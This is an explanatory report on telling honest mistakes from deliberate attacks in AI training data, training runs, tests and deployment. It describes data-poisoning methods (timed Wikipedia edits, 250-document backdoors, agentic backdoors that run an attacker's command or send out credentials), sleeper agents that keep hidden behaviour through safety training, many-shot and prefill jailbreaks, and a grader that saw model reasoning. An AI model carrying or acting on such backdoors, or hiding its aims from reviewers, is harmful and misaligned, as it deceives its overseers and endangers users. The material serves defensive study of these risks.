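Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but AI developers generally train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and any false sentence on a page when it is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. In *frontrunning poisoning*, the attacker edits the page just before it is copied.

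When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia, its snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. The team could usually use earlier snapshots to predict, to within about 30 minutes, when the process would reach a given article. A malicious edit has to be made before then, but late enough that volunteers have little time to undo it. The team compared 18 months of editing records with the snapshot times to find the best time to edit, and estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits made then would end up in the snapshot.

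The joint guidance repeats this as "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia" but omits the condition that nothing except ordinary reverting gets in the attacker's way. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, and they expected limits on editing speed and account bans to keep any attacker well below that figure. An attacker targeting only a few articles could do better than the average, though, by restoring the edit each time a volunteer removed it. Smaller editions may also be easier targets. Of 35 other languages the team examined, 22 had higher estimates than English, and the highest was 25.3%.

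An honest mistake that stays on a page for one hour has less than a 1 in 300 chance of being there when a twice-monthly snapshot reaches the page. An attacker who can time an edit to land within the hour before the snapshot has a much better chance of getting it included, because about a third of reversions take longer than an hour.

Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours, which they calculated would protect 89.5% of them as long as the attacker didn't restore deleted edits. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. The random order helps only against people who time their edits, while the delay also removes honest mistakes because moderators correct those too.

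### How many documents a backdoor takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model size tested. Developers of large language models once had some reason to think that size protected them, because if an attacker needed to control 0.1% of the training text, the amount of poison required would grow with the dataset until nobody could produce enough.

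The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. At every size, it trained some models on about 20 tokens, or fragments of words, per parameter, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest models. It also trained the two smallest sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each began normally and turned to gibberish after a trigger phrase. If this created a backdoor, the finished model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

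The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues measured success by how unpredictable a model's text became after the trigger. They considered a rise of 50 on their scale noticeable damage, and the poisoned models exceeded 200.

They found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success. In the language-switching tests, the attack needed more poisoned examples when the team packed them more densely into each batch of training text. They tentatively suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text to learn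 the behaviour, and that dense packing gives it fewer updates for the same number of poisoned examples.

A few hundred honest mistakes would rarely create a backdoor, because they don't all train the model to make the same association, but consistent mistakes might. If an import script marked every scan from one clinic "routine", and that clinic stamped its logo on the images, the model could learn to treat the logo as a sign of health. A test for backdoors might detect this association even though nobody planned it.

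Anthropic restricts the result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a well-behaved assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data.

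An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this would work with comments planted on ordinary web pages. About 3.4% of the sampled pages had a comment section, 71.9% of simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. The product of these rates is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. The team considers this feasible with automated posting.

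That calculation probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, whereas the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain far less poison than 250 of those documents. Graf and colleagues also found that using a model to rewrite web text before training removes gibberish of this kind, though about two-thirds of planted factual claims survive. They simulated the comments, so their estimate doesn't account for any spam protection on a live site.

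Two experiments give different impressions of how much of the effect of planted data survives later training. In one, Graf and colleagues filled 0.1% of the training text with comments that favoured one company over a rival. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones.

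Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend. They planted a backdoor that made an AI agent run an attacker's command, again with poison as 0.1% of the text, and then put the model through three stages of clean training. With a trigger that occurs naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in their largest model (4 billion parameters) and 13.1% in the smallest. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate in the largest model was 10.5%.

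The difference may come from what the attackers planted. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can easily weaken a general preference for one company, but it gives the model no chance to unlearn a response to a trigger that never appears in those conversations.

Neither experiment repeats the 250-document test. The closest is a single run in which Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, and the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. If the average document length was the same, their main experiments used around 500,000 documents. The evidence so far suggests that a few hundred documents can plant a crude behaviour in a raw model, but that it takes many more to plant a dangerous behaviour that works reliably in a finished agent.

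### Testing the controls against both causes

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the code, so the hospital can record the hash of every scan and check that it still matches before training. This check detects changes equally well whether a failing disk or an intruder caused them. But if a radiologist mislabels a scan on Monday and the hospital records the hash on Tuesday, the mislabeled scan will pass the check, as will any scan that an attacker poisoned before Tuesday.

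Hashes would stop split-view poisoning, and six of the datasets adopted them after Carlini and colleagues contacted the curators. But hashes also cause many false alarms. The team had first downloaded one collection of 3.3 million images in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of these were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A downloader that discards every mismatch loses the other 1.8 million, many of which may only have been resized or saved in another format. If some kinds of website alter their images more than others, the remaining sample also becomes less representative, so a control against attackers can introduce an error. A *perceptual hash* tolerates small changes and would keep more of the images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes it.

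A label audit, by contrast, can find errors that people made before anyone recorded a hash, but it works badly against records that someone chose with care. The hospital's random check of 500 labels out of 50,000, for instance, has only about a 26% chance of including any of the 30 that a saboteur changed. An algorithm like that of Northcutt and colleagues can search the whole set, but it looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, and a saboteur can pick borderline scans on which either label looks plausible. It may also find nothing when a poisoned record has a correct label and a hidden trigger in the image.

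Filters for suspicious text have a similar weakness. Hu and colleagues wrote their most effective poison as ordinary prose, which is hard for a filter to detect, and even a small fraction that gets through may be enough to poison the model. Their poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so an ordinary test would not have exposed them. The joint guidance recommends removing statistically unusual records, but in hospital data some of these records describe rare diseases, and deleting them makes the training set worse.

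The agencies also recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples if there are only a few. This is sensible for random errors, since large models tolerate a good deal of noise. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to gibberish and switched languages in the training text varied with model size and training stage, but this kind of general damage is different from a backdoor.

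The advice to dilute poisoned data with clean data looks weak against backdoors. In fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, a hundred times more clean data made little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect, at least in small models and mostly with harmless traits such as a preference for owls. Souly and colleagues also found that training on clean data after the poisoning slowly weakened a backdoor, so the order of the data may matter more than the proportions.

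*Provenance*, the record of where data came from and who changed it, helps with both error and attack. If the hospital discovers that a scanner had the wrong contrast setting in March, it can find every scan the machine produced that month. It can also find every label changed through a contractor's account if that account is found to have been compromised. Without the record, it might have to recheck all 50,000 scans in either case. The agencies recommend a signed log that people can add to but not delete from, so that nobody can secretly rewrite the history.

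For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and separating comments from the main article. This would reduce careless rumours as well as planted ones, but it would also lose some useful discussion.

Provenance still doesn't show whether a record is true. A trusted radiologist can be wrong, and a log entry under her account doesn't prove that she made it. Provenance is most useful to the hospital after an audit or complaint has uncovered one bad record and staff need to know which others to suspect.

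### Telling drift from poisoning

*Data drift* is a change in the data that reaches a working system, caused, for example, by an ageing population or a new type of scanner. It can reduce accuracy without anyone doing anything wrong. At first it affects only the model's inputs, but operators commonly respond by retraining on recent data, as the agencies advise, and the model then learns from the changed data. Regular retraining also gives attackers repeated chances to poison the training data, so new data needs the same checks as the original set.

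The speed of a change is weak evidence of whether drift or an attack caused it. The joint guidance gives the rule of thumb that slow, gradual changes suggest drift and abrupt, dramatic ones suggest an attack. But the first cause of drift it lists, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would produce an abrupt change. An attacker can also work slowly, adding a few records a week, and a well-made backdoor may cause no visible change in accuracy until somebody uses the trigger. An abrupt change is still a reason to investigate quickly.

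Suppose the share of emergency scans labelled "urgent" falls from 12% to 7%. The hospital can check several things:

- whether the stored files still match their hashes, since drift in new patients can't alter old files;
- whether the fall comes from one scanner, clinic or account, and whether a repair or software update happened on the same day;
- whether admission records or a neighbouring hospital show the same change in patients;
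- whether radiologists who reread a sample without seeing the labels agree with them.

If rereading the scans confirms their labels and admissions show fewer urgent patients, drift is the likely explanation. If the labels are wrong only on scans that one account edited at night, poisoning becomes much more plausible, although a badly written script running under that account could produce the same errors.

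Carlini and colleagues had to make this kind of judgement when they looked for signs that someone had already carried out split-view poisoning. They could learn little from changed images alone, because some 175 million images in the collection of about 400 million had changed within five months of its release. They therefore looked for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. They found nothing that looked malicious among a few thousand domains from that collection. In a smaller collection, one domain fitted the pattern. Its new owner had bought it to resell and was answering every image request with an advertisement.

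## Training and testing the model

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to raise a score. At the hospital, the score rises when the model ranks a scan the way the radiologists labelled it. The score is the computer's only guide to what the hospital wants, so a mistake in the code that calculates it, or in the settings that select the data, changes what the model learns. The run normally finishes without an error message.

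Suppose the training script stores "urgent" as 1 and "routine" as 0, and a developer tidying the code accidentally swaps them. A saboteur could make the same edit in about ten seconds. In either case, the model learns to send patients with collapsed lungs to the back of the queue. As with a faulty batch of labels, testers who use the same script won't notice.

### Errors in real training runs

Something similar happened at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how a team there trained a language model to continue texts in ways that people liked. People compared samples of its writing, and a second model, called a *reward model*, learned to predict their ratings. The team then trained the language model to raise the predicted rating, *r*. To keep its writing natural, they subtracted a penalty, *K*, that grew as the text moved away from ordinary language.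 The score was *r* − β*K*, where β sets the penalty's weight.

The model was meant to maximize *r* − β*K*, where *r* is the reward and β*K* is a penalty for departing from natural language. One change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals left the penalty in force. The score became −*r* − β*K*, which trained the model to write the worst-rated text it could in fluent English. Reversing the whole score would have given −*r* + β*K*, which rewards departing from natural language and usually produces gibberish. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The team was asleep at the time and discovered the problem when training had finished.

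"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggests copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker on an assembly line stop production, so that any labeller could halt a training run. This works against both error and attack, because a labeller who sees bad output can stop the run without knowing whether a colleague or an intruder changed the code.

Later errors have been harder to see in the output. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model and its tests, reports two mistakes with training data. Early versions of the model obeyed harmful *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before its customers use it. In one test, a system prompt told them to help sell sham medical products, and they complied almost every time. When Anthropic investigated, it found that it had left out the only fine-tuning dataset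 that contained harmful system prompts. It didn't think this was the only cause, and it needed several other changes to training to bring the final model's compliance back down to the low rate of earlier models.

The other mistake was including about 150,000 transcripts from one of Anthropic's own experiments in the training data for Claude Opus 4. In the experiment, a fictional firm called Jones Foods trains an AI system. The copies lacked the prompts explaining that the setting was fictional, and an early version of the model sometimes referred to Jones Foods as if it were real. Further training mostly stopped this, but Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment. It said it would add marker strings to transcripts it published, so that developers could filter them out. The problem may have continued despite that fix. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists repeated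 training on such transcripts among the topics of the company's August 2026 report, along with a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* takes another case from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers want to read it for signs of bad intentions, and they try not to grade it because grading may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well. A technical error exposed this reasoning to the grader in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected two earlier models.

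Redwood argues that someone who inspected 100 random samples of what the grader received would probably have caught this error, provided they knew what to look for. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance of seeing none in 100 is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. But the company had previously made a similar mistake that affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, and 100 random samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including one of those. For errors this rare, Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that a process to catch most faulty training tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, though it says it is guessing about how the company works internally.

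### Corrupted ratings

Human ratings contain many honest mistakes. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe reversed preferences as ubiquitous in such data and propose a training method that accounts for them. They build on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a person prefers the answer with the higher reward. A difference of 2.2 gives a probability of about 90%.

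If raters then reverse 20% of their choices at random, the better answer wins only 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A reward model trained on these ratings will learn a difference of about 1.05 instead of 2.2. It still scores the better answer higher, and the order would reverse only if raters reversed more than half of their choices. Xu and colleagues give each pair of answers its own probability of a flip, which is more realistic because people make more mistakes on close or confusing comparisons.

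An attacker can concentrate the flips on one topic. Reversing every rating about one drug may change only 1% of the whole dataset, but it gives that drug a flip rate of 100%. The damage may also spread to other subjects. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject inverted its preferences in seven others. The same data had a less complete effect on the underlying language model. The experiment gave extra training to a finished reward model, so 1,000 harmful pairs might have less effect when mixed into a large set of honestly labeled ones.

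An import script could cause the same inversion without an attacker by swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" columns in a file of a thousand pairs. An easy safeguard against both the accident and the attack is to keep a few hundred pairs with obvious answers and check that the reward model ranks them correctly before every run. This would have caught a reward model that had learned everything backwards. It would miss an attack on a single drug unless the set included that drug, and it would also have missed the 2019 bug if the sign changed after the reward model computed its scores.

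Honest raters can also mistrain a model by taking shortcuts. The OpenAI team asked people to judge summaries of articles, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The team suspected that raters were checking for copying because it is a quick way to confirm accuracy. The system also used ratings soon after they arrived, so some of a poor rater's work could enter the reward model before anyone identified the problem. The team's remedy was to collect ratings in batches, which leaves time for checks before training. The delay would give the same chance to catch a rater who was lying.

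### Models and files from outside

Few organisations train everything themselves. The hospital would probably start with a *base model* trained by someone else and adapt it with its own scans. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, classifies tampering with a model as a supply chain attack. Because the catalogue covers attacks, a buyer needs a separate checklist for the supplier's honest mistakes.

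A supplier's model can carry a backdoor that a normal trial won't reveal. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an AI agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned version carried a date in 2026 and an extra command that sent login credentials to an attacker. The agent gave users the same answer whatever the date, but in 2026 it also ran the command. A tester who read only its answers would have found nothing in either 2025 or 2026. To find the backdoor, a tester has to record the agent's actions and vary the date.

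Opening a model file can run malicious code. Smith and Ingram explain that Pickle, a common format for saving Python objects, allows a file to run any code when a program loads it. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a large public library of models, and they still found some a year later despite new protections. Keras, a popular toolkit, introduced a "safe mode" for a similar weakness, but an attacker can bypass it by saving the file in the older format, which newer versions still load to support old models.

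The software around a model can carry an attack too. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, another widely used toolkit. The installer gave the public index priority, so developers who followed a normal procedure got the wrong package without making any mistake they could have noticed. The package collected usernames and sensitive files from their machines.

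Smith and Ingram also describe backdoors that become active when a developer compresses a model to run on cheaper hardware. Compression rounds the weights, and an attacker can choose weights that make the model behave well before rounding and badly afterwards. Rounding can also make a model somewhat less accurate even when nobody has tampered with it. The hospital should therefore test the compressed file it will install, even if the supplier has already tested the original.

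### Stolen and exposed weights

A company can lose control of a model's weights through theft or by accidentally leaving them in a public folder. In either case, anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's restrictions. Investigators who suspect theft look for a compromised account and assume that the thief will return. If the exposure was accidental, they close the folder and check the download log to see whether anyone downloaded the weights.

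SecurityWeek reported that AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of private data through a misconfigured storage container while updating open-source training material on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The data included backups of two employees' workstations, passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The security firm Wiz found the exposure during a routine internet scan for such errors. Any model weights in the container would have been exposed too, and a leaked key could let someone later steal weights from a properly secured container.

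Morris, in *Anthropic Security Lapse Exposes Unreleased AI Model Details*, reports that in March 2026 a misconfigured content management system at Anthropic left open about 3,000 internal files, including details of an unreleased model. The company blamed human error and said its AI systems were not involved. Fortune (2026) compared the episode with similar lapses at Apple, Google and several games companies, so the mistake is not unique to AI developers.

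A deliberate case occurred the following month. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that a handful of unauthorised people had gained access to the company's restricted model, apparently by guessing where it was located. This unauthorised use was less serious than theft of the weights, because a company can cut off intruders who use its model but can't take back a copied file.

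Excessive permissions can contribute to both accidental and deliberate losses. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, ran its own code as a custom job on Google's Vertex AI platform. The job's account could create, delete, read and write to every storage bucket in the project. An honest user might never notice these permissions, but an intruder who could start such a job might use them to copy or replace any model stored there. Narrower permissions and a limit on how much data can leave the network would reduce the damage from both thieves and careless engineers. An outside scan like Wiz's can find open folders, but it can't stop a thief who has a valid password.

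### What each control can catch

Developers have four main ways to protect the training process. In *code review*, a second person reads every change. *Change control* requires a record and an approval for changes to code, data and settings. A *reproducible run* produces the same model when someone repeats it with the recorded code, data and settings. In *model signing*, the developer uses a secret key to attach a signature to the finished model file, and anyone can use the signature to check that the file hasn't changed.

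| Control | Honest mistake it can catch | Deliberate act it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Swapped labels or a reversed sign | A crude malicious edit | An edit written to look harmless; bugs that hide one another |
| Change control | A dataset missing from the approved list | A change nobody approved | A bad change that somebody approved |
| Reproducible run | A disk fault or wrong file during training | Weights altered after training | Faults in the recorded code or data |
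| Model signing | A file damaged in transit | A file that an intruder replaced | Faults present before signing; an old version with a valid signature |

Anthropic's missing dataset shows how much the choice of check matters. A reviewer could have read every line of code without finding anything wrong. A second run from the same data list would have produced the same faulty model, and its signature would have been valid. Comparing that list with the previous run's would have revealed the gap in seconds, as long as someone had to explain each difference.

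Smith and Ingram recommend checksums or digital signatures for third-party models. A checksum, which is a hash of the file, detects accidental damage, but an attacker who controls the download page can replace the checksum along with the file. To forge a signature, the attacker also needs the developer's secret key. A signature doesn't verify the developer's honesty or competence, so a backdoored model signed by the person who planted the backdoor will pass the signature check. Smith and Ingram therefore also advise loading third-party models in an isolated environment first and scanning them for malicious code.

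Reproducible runs are realistic for the hospital, which could retrain its small model over a weekend. A developer of large language models may find it too expensive to repeat a run, and thousands of chips working in parallel can produce slightly different weights each time because they add numbers in a different order. Repeating a short part of the run from a saved copy of the model is cheaper, but an intruder could have tampered with a different part.

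### Average failures and worst cases

In an ordinary test, testers sample cases like those the model will be used on and count its failures. Suppose the hospital tries its model on 3,000 randomly chosen scans and the model never misses a collapsed lung. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*) to the power of 3,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

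At 50,000 scans a year, a rate of 0.1% would still allow 50 missed cases. The rule also assumes that the test scans resemble next year's scans and that the testers recognise every failure. If they overlook half the failures, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The scans must also be independent, because 3,000 scans from 300 patients contain much less information than 3,000 scans from 3,000 patients.

The rule gives no limit on the failure rate when an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose a model has a backdoor that responds to a pattern of pixels found by chance in one scan in a billion. A random test of 3,000 scans has a 3 in a million chance of including the pattern, and even a test of 30 million has only about a 3% chance. The saboteur who planted the backdoor can add the pattern to any scan, and the model may then fail every time. The low failure rate on random scans is still correct, but it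 does not apply to scans that someone has chosen.

Red teamers search for failures as an attacker would, by looking at what went wrong, changing the input and trying again. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with *many-shot* prompts, which place a new harmful request after a long fake conversation in which the assistant has already behaved badly. The model gave harmful advice about 25% of the time, a rate similar to that of earlier models. The company also found that writing the start of a harmful answer for the model could lead it to write the rest. Software developers with direct access to the model can do this but ordinary chat users can't, so a random sample of customer chats would contain few examples.

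The 25% is the success rate of one attack, and another attack could do better. It does not measure how often the model gives harmful advice in normal use. A red team can prove that a failure exists, but if it finds none, the result depends on who was searching, for how long and with what access, so a useful report states all of these. Red teams can also overlook everyday failures that random sampling finds easily, such as poor rankings for scans from one old machine, so the hospital needs both kinds of test.

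### Do tests and safety training detect backdoors?

Hubinger and colleagues provided the best-known evidence in 2024 with models they called sleeper agents. They trained the models to behave normally until a cue appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt, and then to write harmful text. According to *SilentCall*, this behaviour persisted through safety training, the further training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) states that such models also pass standard safety evaluations. One likely reason is that the cue never comes up, as in clean fine-tuning.

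Several groups have since built detectors, with better results than the 2024 work might suggest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reviews a Microsoft scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the calculation used for the hospital's scans, the true rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner did less well when the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which takes a different form each time. It reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models with this kind of backdoor.

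The same review reports that specialised training that perturbs a model's internal workings has removed backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models tested. Ordinary safety training still does not reliably remove them, and no method can yet certify that a model is free of backdoors.

Other detectors examine the model's internals. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a trigger made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. Internal features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, whereas a hospital using a downloaded model would not. They also found that a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching it off may leave the backdoor working.

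Studies differ on how exact a trigger has to be, which affects how easily a red team could find one by chance. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words also activated the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a search of a reconstructed sleeper agent produced many phrases about deployment, the theme of the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. Some ways of planting a backdoor may well produce more exact triggers than others. The sleeper agent search was still useful, because a cluster of odd phrases on one theme shows an investigator where to look.

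Some claims go beyond their evidence. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) calls its detector "production-ready" based on 92.5% accuracy and no false positives in a test on one backdoored model. The paper leaves larger trials, other models and subtler kinds of backdoor to future work. A more general weakness is that researchers plant most of the backdoors in these experiments themselves. Real attackers could also test their backdoors against a public detector first, as they could with the hospital's label checks.

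### Errors in the tests

Test sets contain wrong answers, such as the label errors in ImageNet, and tests of AI models' programming ability have had worse problems. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and has to repair the code, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after three experts had independently checked each task.

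OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. In one, a correct solution failed unless it named a new function "get_annotation". Other tests checked for fixes for bugs that the description left out.

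OpenAI chose these tasks because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The tests could therefore account for much of the gap between that score and 100%.

The audit also found an error in the opposite direction, which raised scores because models had seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI discovered this through a kind of red teaming, in which GPT-5 questioned three other models for up to 15 turns each to find out what they remembered, changing its approach according to their replies. Each of the three could reproduce an original repair or the wording of a task. The tasks came from public code, which many developers train on, so this could happen without anyone cheating. Deliberate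 training on the answers would raise the score in the same way, and a buyer can't tell from the score alone which happened.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents under human supervision confirmed that 200 of these were broken, while a separate panel of engineers judged 249 to be broken. The reviewers looked only at flagged tasks, so they may have missed other broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

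The engineers thought that the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks was a test that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Such a test makes a model look better than it is. Whether a lenient test or an overly strict one is more dangerous depends on what the test is for. If a company wants to know whether a model can safely maintain hospital software, a lenient test could lead it to release a bad product. If it wants to know whether the model could write a cyberattack, an overly strict test is more dangerous because the model would seem less capable than it is. A saboteur would choose whichever error led to the decision he wanted, and could introduce it by editing the scoring code instead of the model. The controls on training code should therefore cover test code too.

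### What a clean record supports

Passing its tests is evidence that a model lacks a fault only if a model with that fault would probably have failed them. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 1% chance that its base model has a backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests almost never include the trigger, so after 3,000 perfect results the chance is still 1%. A clean result from a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and raises no false alarms would reduce it to about 0.12%. But a clean scan doesn't reduce the chance that the model has a type of backdoor the scanner can't detect.

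Anthropic used this kind of argument for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research, the company concluded that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", partly because its assessment would probably have detected a model with consistently bad aims. The strength of that conclusion depends on how likely detection was. The error that exposed the model's reasoning to the reward weakened one source of evidence, because bad aims are harder to detect in the reasoning of a model that has learned to make it look acceptable. However, Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's case didn't rely much on that source.

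The hospital can infer more from testing about accidents than about attacks. A large random test that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the likely failure rate, but only for the patients and machines sampled and the exact file tested. A signature lets the hospital confirm that it is installing that same file. A new scanner, further fine-tuning or compression of the model makes the old result less relevant, and someone has to decide which tests to repeat.

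The evidence needed for release also depends on whether later checks would catch a failure. If the model only sets the order of the queue and a radiologist still reads every scan within a few hours, a hidden fault may delay a diagnosis but is unlikely to prevent it. If the hospital plans to send patients home based on the model's output alone, 3,000 clean results are too few.

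## Deployment, everyday use and retirement

A model that has passed every test can still do harm if somebody installs it badly. A hospital that tested the model file, for example, probably didn't test the settings that staff choose on the day of installation, such as which folders the system may read, which password it uses, which version of the model it loads and which filters check its output.

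### Errors in configuration

Suppose the hospital retrains its X-ray model because the old one did badly on scans from the emergency ward, and a technician then installs the old file by mistake. The old file has a valid signature, the system starts normally and the rankings look plausible. An intruder could make the same switch to bring back a weakness he knows how to exploit. The hospital can catch both the mistake and the attack by comparing the hash of the running file with that of the approved one, and by running twenty scans that the two versions rank differently.

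An API key is a password that one program uses to call another. A developer who publishes a script can easily leave the key in it, and anyone who finds it can use the model at the hospital's expense or read any data the key gives access to. If the key expires after a day and works for only one task, that person can do much less damage, whether a developer leaked the key or a thief stole it.

Excessive permissions matter more now that AI assistants can reach email, files and databases. Many assistants connect to these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for finding and using outside tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) reports that the early standard had no way to check who was connecting, and that the checks it now supports are optional. The paper cites research by the company Knostic that found more than 1,800 MCP servers on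 the public internet with no such check switched on. The count doesn't show how many of them held anything sensitive.

Users also widen permissions, often further than they realize. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people using the company's programming agent from a command line had written a rule that lets it run some kinds of command without asking. Only 5% had allowed every command, but another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python. That is almost as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

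A filter can also stop working without anyone at the organisation changing it. In January 2026, Microsoft 365 customers reported that its assistant, Copilot Chat, was using emails labelled "confidential" in its answers, despite a rule they had set against it. In a notice of 3 February, quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026) reports that the company later confirmed the fault.

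An administrator who reviewed the settings would have found them all correct. A better check is to put a harmless email with a confidential label in each folder every day and ask the assistant about it. A test that used only the inbox would probably have missed the fault, which appeared to be limited to other folders. The daily check would also show if an intruder had switched off the rule.

### Users who mean no harm

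In its guidance on threat modelling for AI systems, Microsoft asks teams to plan for "accidental misuse", meaning failures that cause unintended harm. The term is awkward because misuse normally implies intent, and these users are making errors. Microsoft describes three common patterns.

The first pattern is overestimating the system's intelligence. A junior doctor might take a low score from the X-ray model to mean that the lungs are healthy, when the score only sets the scan's place in the queue. The second is unintended use, which includes assuming that a safeguard exists when it doesn't. A clinic might run the model on children's scans although the hospital trained it on adults', or assume that a radiologist checks the rankings overnight when nobody does. The third is overreliance, in which people accept wrong or incomplete output, typically because the system's design makes errors hard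 to spot.

These patterns need different controls. The hospital can stop some unintended use by having the system reject any scan whose record gives an age under 18. To counter overestimation, it can label the score "queue position" instead of "risk". Overreliance is harder to reduce, partly because the obvious remedy, showing people the evidence behind an answer, can make it worse.

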